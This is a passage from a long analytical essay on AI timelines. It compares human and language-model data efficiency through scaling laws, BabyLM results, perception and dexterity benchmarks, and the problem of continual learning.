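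According to this version of the argument, human-level learning efficiency is also a long way off. Researchers have tried for decades to match it and failed. Larger networks learn from less data, but the trend suggests that they would still need more data than people even if they grew by a few more orders of magnitude. Evolution's search took so long that a modest search for better designs probably wouldn't succeed. Efficient learning doesn't seem to require a network as big as a brain, so researchers' failure to achieve it with small networks suggests that they would also struggle with large ones.

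Kokotajlo called this a good argument but was not persuaded. He had made up some of the claims because they would convince him if they were true, and some of them seemed false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that energy efficiency or control would delay flight.

### How large the gap is

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. That is at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total at under 100 million by the age of 13. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, which comes to 33 million by three and 142 million by 13. These figures agree to within a factor of about two.

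Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people have heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With 10 trillion and 100 trillion as the two ends, and a token counted as a word, the ratios are:

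10¹³ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 50,000

10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 500,000

These ratios overstate the difference in one way, because a leading model has also learned more law, medicine and programming than any one adult. A fairer test would compare people and models at the same level of ability, or train models on only as many words as a person encounters.

### The dispute over the 2020 scaling law

Shah agreed with Kokotajlo's main argument but took the stronger version of the data argument more seriously. In the discussion under the post, he predicted that neural networks would not match people's data efficiency. He reasoned that evolution can build some knowledge of the world into a brain, and that engineers will find this harder to do and so will need more data to compensate. He based his confidence mainly on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss (its error at predicting text) from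 its size and the amount of data. These formulas are fitted to the results of many training runs.

The formula they were discussing is now of historical interest. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published it in 2020, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ D]^0.103

A third participant, who had studied the 2020 work closely, explained that it implies that if either size or data is far behind the other, adding more of the plentiful one achieves very little. Putting numbers into the formula shows this.

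| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 1.46 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 1.35 |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1.37 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 0.82 |

If a task needs 10¹⁵ parameters, it also needs a huge amount of data, because with less data a much smaller network would do almost as well. Cotra's forecast relied on this kind of reasoning. Kokotajlo had doubted it, arguing that a network with 10¹³ parameters and 10¹³ data points might already be good enough for transformative work. Shah replied that evolution was presumably also making the best use of computation, so the brain's size should be a fair guide. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger, because there were separate selection pressures for small brains and short childhoods, but none to minimise the total computation that the two determine together.

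The third participant's explanation persuaded Kokotajlo to accept Cotra's method, but the same person then pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that a "data point" has no fixed size. The 2020 formula counts each token as one, but a network of that period processed about a thousand tokens at a time, and it would be equally reasonable to count each thousand-token passage as one. The curves would look identical, but a network with 10¹⁵ parameters would then seem to need 10¹² data points instead of 10¹⁵. The formula can predict how networks of a given kind will improve with more text, but it can't put a brain and a language model on the same scale, because it doesn't specify how many data points there are in a minute of a child's life.

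Shah and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what Cotra called the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to a network has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a network that predicts text, but might take months for one that runs a company. Training takes more data when the horizon is longer. The disagreement mattered less than they expected. When each of them assumed only short horizons in his own version of Cotra's model, Shah got a median date of 2041 and Kokotajlo got 2031, so their other settings must have accounted for much of the difference between their forecasts.

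### The formula since 2022

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the 2020 formula two years later. People call theirs the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the part of text that nobody could predict. The old formula had no such floor, so it implied that a large enough network with enough data would predict every word perfectly. The new law also changed the recommended way to scale. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), it showed that developers with plenty of data should increase size and data together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice they use about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

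In a related argument about GPT-3's cost, Kokotajlo reported that people he knew expected existing tricks to make training like GPT-3's more efficient by several factors of ten. Shah answered that a thousandfold saving would bring the cost down to about $1,000, and he offered to bet at ten to one that nobody would manage that within a year. Kokotajlo then suggested a hundredfold saving in computation by 2030, which Shah thought likely enough that he wouldn't bet against it at those odds. Kokotajlo estimated that Cotra's assumptions put the hundredfold saving at around 2037.

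Algorithms have since improved about 3.0-fold a year, according to the figures in Alexander's retrospective. At that rate, a hundredfold saving takes 4.2 years and a thousandfold saving takes 6.3. Shah was therefore right about the one-year bet, but the hundredfold saving should have arrived by about 2025, far ahead of Cotra's schedule. The rate is an average for the whole field, not a measurement of one model that matches GPT-3. It is also weak evidence about data efficiency, because one of the ideas that made training cheaper was to use smaller networks and more text. Kokotajlo's acquaintances were right that costs would collapse, but networks have since been trained on more data than ever.

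The Chinchilla law also shows how little size alone can do about the gap. When developers divide their computation in the best way, the size term in the formula is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big for the same loss. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of:

1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

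Patel gives this as roughly ten. He guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so a network with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would be 20 times as large. By the same formula, it would need about 4.5 times less data, which would only reduce the gap from a factor of 50,000 to about 11,000. The stronger argument was right that bigger networks of the current kind won't close the gap.

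### Do people learn fast because of what they already know?

Kokotajlo asked the participant who had explained the 2020 formula whether the gap was real. Adults may learn quickly mainly because they can draw on decades of earlier experience, much as GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples after being trained on billions of words.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* develops this idea at length. Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to remove clues that people rely on, for example by turning meaningful objects into plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When the main clues about objects were hidden together, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, and many fell back on memorising moves. Removing most of the clues made little difference to a learning program,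 which had never used them. So a large part of people's speed at a new game comes from knowing about ladders, spikes and gravity before they start.

The essay also argues that children take in sights, sounds and other sensations along with words, and that these may amount to as much data as a leading model's training text. Estimates of the amount vary enormously, depending on what counts as a data point. Patel puts it at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, while Kokotajlo counted every bit that reaches the brain and got 10¹⁶ over a lifetime. Byrnes and Patel both object that people who are born blind miss nearly all of this data and are just as intelligent. This is a strong objection to the idea that the quantity of sensory data alone makes people intelligent, though a blind child still learns a great deal by touching and moving things.

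I find another of Patel's objections harder to answer. A model's training data already contains more text than anyone alive has read, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If prior knowledge were the whole explanation, a trained model should by now learn new skills from as little data as an adult does.

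Frank's study suggests that language models may lack children's ability to get better at learning words as they grow. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to some power. If every hearing of a word counted equally, that power would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 2^10.6, or about 1,550. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech from conversations with children, and the power for these models stayed close to 1.

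The acceleration in children's word learning may come partly from the brain maturing and partly from children using words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports also don't distinguish learning a word from becoming able to pronounce it. But if prior knowledge speeds children up, the models could have benefited from it too, and they didn't. Larger models can learn from examples in a prompt, though usually only after training on far more data than a child receives.

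### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training models on about as many words as a child hears, usually 10 million or 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winning models with those from related studies. The main test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

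The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%. Models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. One trained on 10 million words averaged 65% on those and was hardly better than chance at judging how to form questions. Training on more words, up to 50 million, didn't help with questions. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. The models also read their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once.

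Wilcox et al. (2025), who helped organise the challenge, concluded more positively that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The two assessments are compatible if models can learn common grammar from this much text but need something more for the rare constructions.

Models trained on little text are weaker on knowledge of the world than on grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. Grammar improved acceptably with more data, but meaning and world knowledge improved less than in models trained on artificial text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten of the leading models in the 2026 competition's 10-million-word track, which allows about ten readings of the text. They scored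 67% to 73% on the grammar pairs, but only 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. Perhaps ten million words don't contain enough about how objects behave, and children learn this by handling them.

### Fixed data and plenty of computing power

Until recently, developers had more text than they had the computing power to train on, so they had little reason to use it sparingly. That is changing. Kim and colleagues report that the computation spent on training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year. They therefore asked how good a model can get with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text, which is about as many words as Patel thinks an adult has encountered.

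Training a bigger network on the same text many times soon makes it worse at predicting other text, because it starts memorising the training text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they set up to 30 times higher than usual. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. They extrapolated that infinitely many, infinitely large networks would raise this figure to 5.17.

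Kim and colleagues got a bigger improvement by giving extra training in mathematics to a model that had already learned from general text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain came from choosing better settings, which might also have helped the model trained on more data.

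Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the network after every two passes through the text and trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. Then they combined the copies, giving the more useful ones more weight. After 960 passes in total, the result matched what a simple standard recipe would achieve with 12.9 times the data. Averaging eight ordinary networks had already matched the recipe with about 10 times the data, so most of the gain came from this older technique.

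The combined model answered 49% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Most 13-year-olds would surely do far better, though they have heard no more words than the model was trained on.

It is unclear whether these gains will carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that their gains would persist with more data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which tested networks of up to 600 million parameters, found that extra passes over the data help less as networks and datasets grow.

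### Will engineers get there soon?

Engineers would need four or five successive improvements as large as Mandal and colleagues' to close a 50,000- to 500,000-fold gap. The evidence therefore supports half of the achievability condition. Size and training time, the variables Kokotajlo considers most important, almost certainly won't produce human-level data efficiency by themselves.

The other half of the claim, that no new idea will soon produce this kind of learning, is much less secure. The decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of the era of large language models, collecting more text was cheaper than learning more from it. Researchers have also built programs that learn efficiently in small domains. One 2021 program learned simple video games nearly as quickly as people do, after its designers built in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals.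 Nobody knows how to write down such assumptions for everything an adult deals with, but the result suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the right starting assumptions rather than in a special property of living tissue.

Neither the length of evolution's search nor the small size of the genome shows how hard those assumptions are to find.

### Does transformative AI need it?

An AI may not have to learn a job by doing it, in real time, or more or less alone. The argument that transformative AI must be able to learn from little data assumes all three.

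Developers already produce much of their own data. They have a model attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, check the results automatically, and train it on the successful attempts. This is very wasteful by human standards, but it works when results are easy to check and the model succeeds at least occasionally. Claude had learned from far more text than any mathematician could read, but Levent Alpöge still used it to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Chip design should also suit this method fairly well, since engineers can simulate a chip before making it, but there is no comparable way to check a decision about a war or a merger.

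A model can also learn from a prompt. It can read a company's files before starting work, so its training data doesn't need to cover that company. This partly answers the worry that the world will change faster than a slow learner can keep up, though the model won't retain what it learns this way without some further mechanism.

An AI that needs more experience than a person could gather it through many copies at once. If a job takes a person ten years to master and an AI needs a thousand times as much experience, a single copy would need 10,000 years. But 10,000 copies that pool what they learn could gather that experience in one year, before the job has changed much. Patel adds that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of later uses, and Erdil makes a similar point about spreading it over every copy in use. This can justify spending far more on training an AI than anyone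 could justify spending on one human trainee.

However, running many copies of an AI doesn't reduce the number of damaging mistakes it makes while learning. In a year, 10,000 beginners make as many as one beginner would in 10,000 years, and they need 10,000 companies willing to take them on. The problem is worse for generals, because there aren't enough wars to learn from.

Of the jobs in the stronger argument, leading armies and perhaps managing companies may well require close to human data efficiency, while designing chips and writing AI theory probably don't. AI that did the work of scientists could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, so human-level data efficiency doesn't look necessary for transformative AI in general. It could still be necessary for the parts of research where feedback is slow, such as deciding which problem is worth five years of work. Patel leaves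 open whether AI without it can solve the problems that remain before AI learns as humans do, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

BabyLM itself provides a small piece of evidence on that question. The top model in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University set to work on the problem. The system read the literature, devised training methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Its model scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The lead is narrow, the competition is small, and the model is still far from matching a child.

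## Perception and bodily skill

Object recognition is an early test of Moravec's and Erdil's expectation that machines would struggle most with seeing and moving. Researchers wrote programs that looked for outlines, shading and steady colours, but they were bad at naming the objects in an ordinary photograph.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Each program could offer five labels per photograph. Their network's five labels left out the right one for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The learning method, backpropagation, already existed, but researchers now had more data, in this case 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, and graphics processors, video-game chips that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Two of these chips trained the network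 in under a week.

The network's design also drew on biology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the brains of cats and monkeys that respond to simple patterns. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that by 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima had copied the arrangement of these cells in a program for recognising handwritten characters. Networks of this type apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so one that learns to recognise a cat in the lower left can also recognise a cat at the top. Brooks uses this history to show, correctly, that nobody taught a machine to see just by feeding it raw pixels. Kokotajlo would call the borrowed structure "special sauce". But engineers got it from experiments on cats, without repeating the evolutionary search that produced the cat's brain. Since about 2020 they have achieved the same results using networks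 with much less of this structure built in, when they had enough images to train them.

Anyone who used evolutionary age in 2010 to predict the order in which AI would gain human abilities would have put object recognition near the end. It came about ten years before fluent chatbots, and longer still before the results in mathematics. Erdil can explain this by the huge supply of photographs, but then the prediction rests on the data rather than the ability's age. Computing power would have been a better guide. Moravec's 1984 figures, with his arithmetic corrected, imply that computers fell short of the power needed for vision by a factor of 1.2 million. At the thousandfold growth per decade that he assumed, they would close this gap in twenty years, by 2004. That is eight years too early, but far closer than anyone could have got from the age of the eye. Still, this is a single case, and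 labelling photographs is only a small part of what animals use their eyes for.

### Questions that people find easy

A model that can name every animal in a photograph may still miscount the mugs on a table. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions of this kind. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, it needed no expertise, and failing it would look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. From these questions they built 136 families of four close variants, or 544 questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

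The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family of four questions. But Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got a whole family right on all four tries, and there the five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One model outside the top five scored only 18.6%.

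Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, because passing a family takes sixteen correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, its chance of passing would be:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The real average is much higher than 61%, so the errors can't be random. The models must be almost perfectly reliable on most families and repeatedly wrong on a few.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Since 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, models were at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

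The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that some model had already failed. It also only partly tests old abilities. Animals have needed to judge directions for hundreds of millions of years, but reading a neon sign and following a formatting instruction are recent skills.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why models have so much trouble with pictures. Someone who traces a rope through a tangle moves their eyes along it and looks back whenever they lose their place. A model converts the picture into a fixed series of numbers before it starts to reason. It can still shift its attention within that series, but it seems to do this badly. On 85 realistic pictures that required tracing, careful counting or comparing shapes, three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5,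 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

Brooks notes that networks for labelling photographs, the success story of 2012, do without eye movements because they examine the whole picture in fine detail at once. That works well for labelling, but following a rope apparently relies on eye movements in a way that engineers haven't yet found a substitute for.

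People can also infer things that a scene doesn't directly show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 522 questions, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answers from the wording.

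Guo and colleagues found that 53% of the failures came from misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the way it was facing. Another 41% came from missing something the scene implied, and only 5% from faulty logic. This helps explain why longer reasoning improves results on pictures so little, since a model that has misread the picture reasons from wrong facts.

But the gap is closing quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, scored 23.5% on these questions. Its successors have done better, with Opus 5 scoring 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scoring 44.6%. If these abilities were almost unreachable for AI because they evolved so long ago, we wouldn't expect the score to nearly double in two versions.

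### Does scale help with the earliest abilities?

Those gains could have come from better training methods, larger models or both. The cause matters because Kokotajlo expected most missing features to become achievable as networks grow and train for longer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of size separately in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They gave 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering twelve abilities that children acquire at different stages. One of the earliest is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. To test it, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving the cups around.

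| Ability | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence (early) | 88 | 53 |
| Seeing what someone else sees (middle) | 92 | 43 |
| Understanding intentions (late) | 82 | 85 |
| Choosing and using tools (late) | 92 | 97 |

Larger models did better on the late abilities, but size helped significantly less with seven of the nine earlier ones. Larger models were worse at taking another person's viewpoint. Training models to reason step by step made no significant difference to ten of the twelve abilities.

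This is the best evidence here that scaling alone won't give models the old abilities, but it has several limitations. Children don't develop abilities in the order those abilities evolved, although many animals can keep track of hidden objects. The tool questions are multiple-choice, so they test whether a model recognises the right tool, not whether it could use one. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole test with models from late 2026. However, *BabyVision* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, using 388 questions that children aged 3 to 12 can solve.

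Accuracy rose by more than 6% when the prompt included a short description of the ability being tested, which suggests that some of the knowledge was already present. A model that lacked the concept altogether would probably have gained little from the description. Better training might therefore improve the same network's performance, even where making it larger doesn't.

Li and colleagues' results are also evidence against Brooks's claim that old abilities are a necessary basis for the rest. Models that did well on object permanence, space and the continuity of objects were not much more likely to do well on most of the later abilities, so a model can score highly on those while doing badly on the early ones. Li and colleagues treat this as a defect, because the models lack the foundation that children build on.

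Those high scores may partly reflect shortcuts. Li and colleagues changed 45 of the questions to reverse the correct answer, and many models, including GPT-4o, still gave the familiar one. They also found that scores on most of the twelve abilities predicted how well a model did on other public tests. This supports Brooks less than it seems to, because a better model tends to be better at nearly everything.

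### What robot hands can do

Driving takes good perception but very little dexterity, since the controls are a wheel and some pedals. Machines can now drive, and Narayanan considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers. Handling objects is a harder test of bodily skill.

General-purpose models can already do some manipulation tasks without any training on robots. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) had such models control a simulated arm by choosing where its simple gripper should go and when it should close. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 43%. They did fairly well at placing objects, but struggled with precise arrangements and long sequences of actions.

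A hand with fingers is much harder to control. In *HandsOn* (2026), GPT-6 had to choose the position of a simulated palm and each finger in 66 tasks, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 29 of the 660 attempts, or about 4%, and never succeeded at 54 of the tasks, even though the simulation, unlike the real world, paused while it was thinking. Some of the failures may be due to how the test connected the model to the hand, but *HandsOn* doesn't establish how many.

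Models trained specifically for robots do better. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) lists results for several of them on the same benchmark's 50 core tasks. OpenWAM averaged 29.1%, with 40.8% on basic movements and 22.1% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects. Two others, FastWAM and DM0.5, dropped further, from about 40% on basic movements to about 16% on tasks with a lot of contact. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports that OpenWAM also works on physical robots, where it ranked first across 18 tasks on three kinds of two-armed robot. But these models still fail most of the simulated tasks, so robots that use them are a long way from replacing a mechanic.

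Brooks would expect the drop on contact tasks. In 2025, he argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity because their developers are collecting the wrong data. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training robots on video of people using their hands, which records how fingers move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

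Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. The experiment shows that touch matters a great deal to people, but it is weaker evidence about machines. The woman did eventually light the match without feeling in her fingertips, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

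Brooks's argument about data is stronger. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because people had already worked out how to record and transmit them, and which parts of the signal matter. People have never had a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robots learn to choose each movement directly from what their sensors detect, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

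He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He based this on his own rule for how long robot technology takes to go from a convincing laboratory demonstration to a product. He has an interest in the answer, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but others can check his reasons.

This argument is much closer to what Kokotajlo asked for than Brooks's 1990 argument. It identifies a missing ingredient, gives a reason why more computing power won't supply it, and doesn't rely on how long hands took to evolve. It also implies that someone could overcome the obstacle by building good touch sensors and using them to collect data. Brooks describes one attempt, in which Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own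 and feels some of the forces on its joints, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches.

Some evidence suggests that video can teach more than Brooks allows. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 learned from videos of people and then controlled a real robot hand in four tasks: tidying a table, dealing cards, making fruit juice and picking up eggs. Its improvement was largest on the juice and egg tasks, which require careful contact and coordination of the arm and hand. Four tasks are too few to show general dexterity, and Brooks warned that robot hands often perform one task well in a video and then fail at others. But the result counts against the strongest version of his claim, that pictures alone can't teach a machine to handle things delicately.

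### Does transformative AI need a body?

Even if dexterity takes another twenty years to achieve, that wait delays transformative AI only if transformative AI requires dexterity. The three routes in Karnofsky's definition (paid work, research, and uses such as surveillance) require very different amounts of bodily skill.

Paid work requires the most bodily skill. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of American wages. AI without a body could do all of these jobs and still fall just short of half of American wages. It would fall further short in poorer countries, where more people farm, build and sell in person. Construction, nursing and most factory work would still need human hands or much better robots. AI probably can't meet this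 part of the definition without considerable bodily skill.

Surveillance requires perception but not bodily skill, and recognizing faces and vehicles is the kind of vision that improved after 2012. Persuasion requires neither perception nor bodily skill, but tools for persuasion fall outside the definition.

Research is the most important case, and it depends on the field. Mathematics and software need no body. A new drug or battery has to be made and tested, and Karnofsky specified AI that does everything human scientists do without their help. A strict reading therefore includes the laboratory work, though machines for handling samples don't always need anything like a human hand. In practice, AI could transform the world while people carried out its experiments, but the experiments would limit its speed. If AI makes a fraction p of the work on a project instantaneous and the rest takes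 as long as before, the project goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

Infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, but it would make the project ten times as fast if thinking took 90% of the time. AI could speed up the project further by choosing experiments more wisely and so needing fewer of them, but somebody would still have to do the rest.

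One reply is that AI's lack of bodily skill may not last long once AI can do research. Much of robotics is computer work, such as writing learning algorithms, improving simulators and designing motors and sensors. AI that matched good researchers at these tasks could try many more ideas than people can and train robots in thousands of simulations at once, which would bring forward the skills it lacked. GPT-6 Astra's score of 44% with a simulated arm is modest support for this, because it shows that some of what a model learns from text and pictures carries over to controlling a robot.

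This is a good argument against treating dexterity as a fixed barrier, and it makes Brooks's ten-year rule less secure, since he based it on a period when people did all the research. But the argument is stronger for algorithms than for data. If Brooks is right that robots lack recordings of touch, AI can't produce them by reasoning alone. Simulation could replace some of them if it reproduces slipping, squashing and friction accurately enough. Otherwise people have to build the sensors, wear the gloves and handle many real objects, all of which takes time.

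Robots also take longer than software to spread. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that Waymo began testing its self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that electricity took 40 years to replace steam power in factories. AI might shorten such delays by designing factories and robots that are easier to build. Building and deploying robots would still require metal, permits and people willing to accept their help with tasks such as lifting an elderly parent out of bed.

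## Continual learning and consciousness

A robot that helps an elderly man out of bed has to learn which shoulder hurts him and remember it the next morning. Human carers do this without thinking, but today's neural networks mostly can't, because their weights stay fixed after release. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, is therefore one of the features people most often say AI lacks.

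Many biologists think all mammals are conscious, but few people are confident that any machine is. Continual learning and consciousness cause different problems for anyone who argues that transformative AI is far away. Almost everyone agrees that continual learning would be very useful, so the main dispute is over how soon engineers will achieve it. But it isn't clear that transformative AI needs consciousness at all.

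### Why new learning damages old knowledge

A network spreads what it has learned over weights that many different skills share, so a change that teaches it one thing can spoil another. A toy network with two inputs and two weights shows how:

output = a × x₁ + b × x₂

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using the weights a = 1 and b = 1. Someone then trains it on one new example, in which the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would give both answers correctly, but training doesn't find them because it measures only the error on the new example.

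Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The obvious remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, as ordinary training does on a huge scale by shuffling all the material together. But doing this to teach a model one fact about one man's shoulder is very expensive.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, described a less demanding compromise in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Cursor, which makes programming software, collects data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch, so no single example can do much harm. The company reported in September 2025 that an autocomplete model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them 28% more often. Javed considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning. He says someone who wants to teach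 the model something specific doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

Networks that train for a long time also get worse at learning anything new, which is a less familiar problem. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler linear model. So a method that only protected old knowledge wouldn't be enough for continual learning.

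### Context, notes and retraining

Developers have three partial substitutes for continual learning. They can put information in the model's context, which is the text it can read while it works. They can let it write notes to a file and read them later. Or they can include the new material when they train the next model.

Karpathy compared the first of these to working memory. In his interview with Patel, he called what a model retains from training "a hazy recollection", like someone's memory of a book they read a year ago. Everything in the model's context, however, is directly available to it. A model usually gives a roughly correct account of a book it saw in training, and a much better account of a chapter in its context.

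Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, put numbers on the difference, using Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The version with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights can hold:

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits for each training token

While reading a prompt, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. A model can store a lot without learning much from it, but this difference helps explain why models often seem cleverest about information in their prompt.

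They also show why developers can't let the context grow for ever. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so at 320 kilobytes per token, a year of hearing 30,000 words a day would take up about 4.6 terabytes for one user. Newer designs store less per token, and a model can summarise as it goes, but a summary leaves things out.

Written notes are also limited, because people can't write down much of what they know how to do. In a June 2025 essay, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has to play straight from the notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, but notes work much better for a job like programming, where the code, test results and record of past changes are already in writing.

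Retraining does change the weights, so it could in principle capture this kind of skill, but it is slow and produces one model for everybody. Adult brains can also be slow to relearn something basic. Javed mentions people who can't walk because they have lost their sense of where their limbs are. They can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years, which is longer than AI companies now take to replace a model. Brains learn small things much faster, and an employee starting a new job mostly has to learn small things.

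### Can a language model be the starting point?

Sutton thinks these substitutes don't address the main problem. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he mainly objected that a language model has no goal in the world and so can't discover during use whether its response was right. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model may produce text expressing surprise, but its weights don't change, whereas an animal adjusts after seeing the results of its actions.

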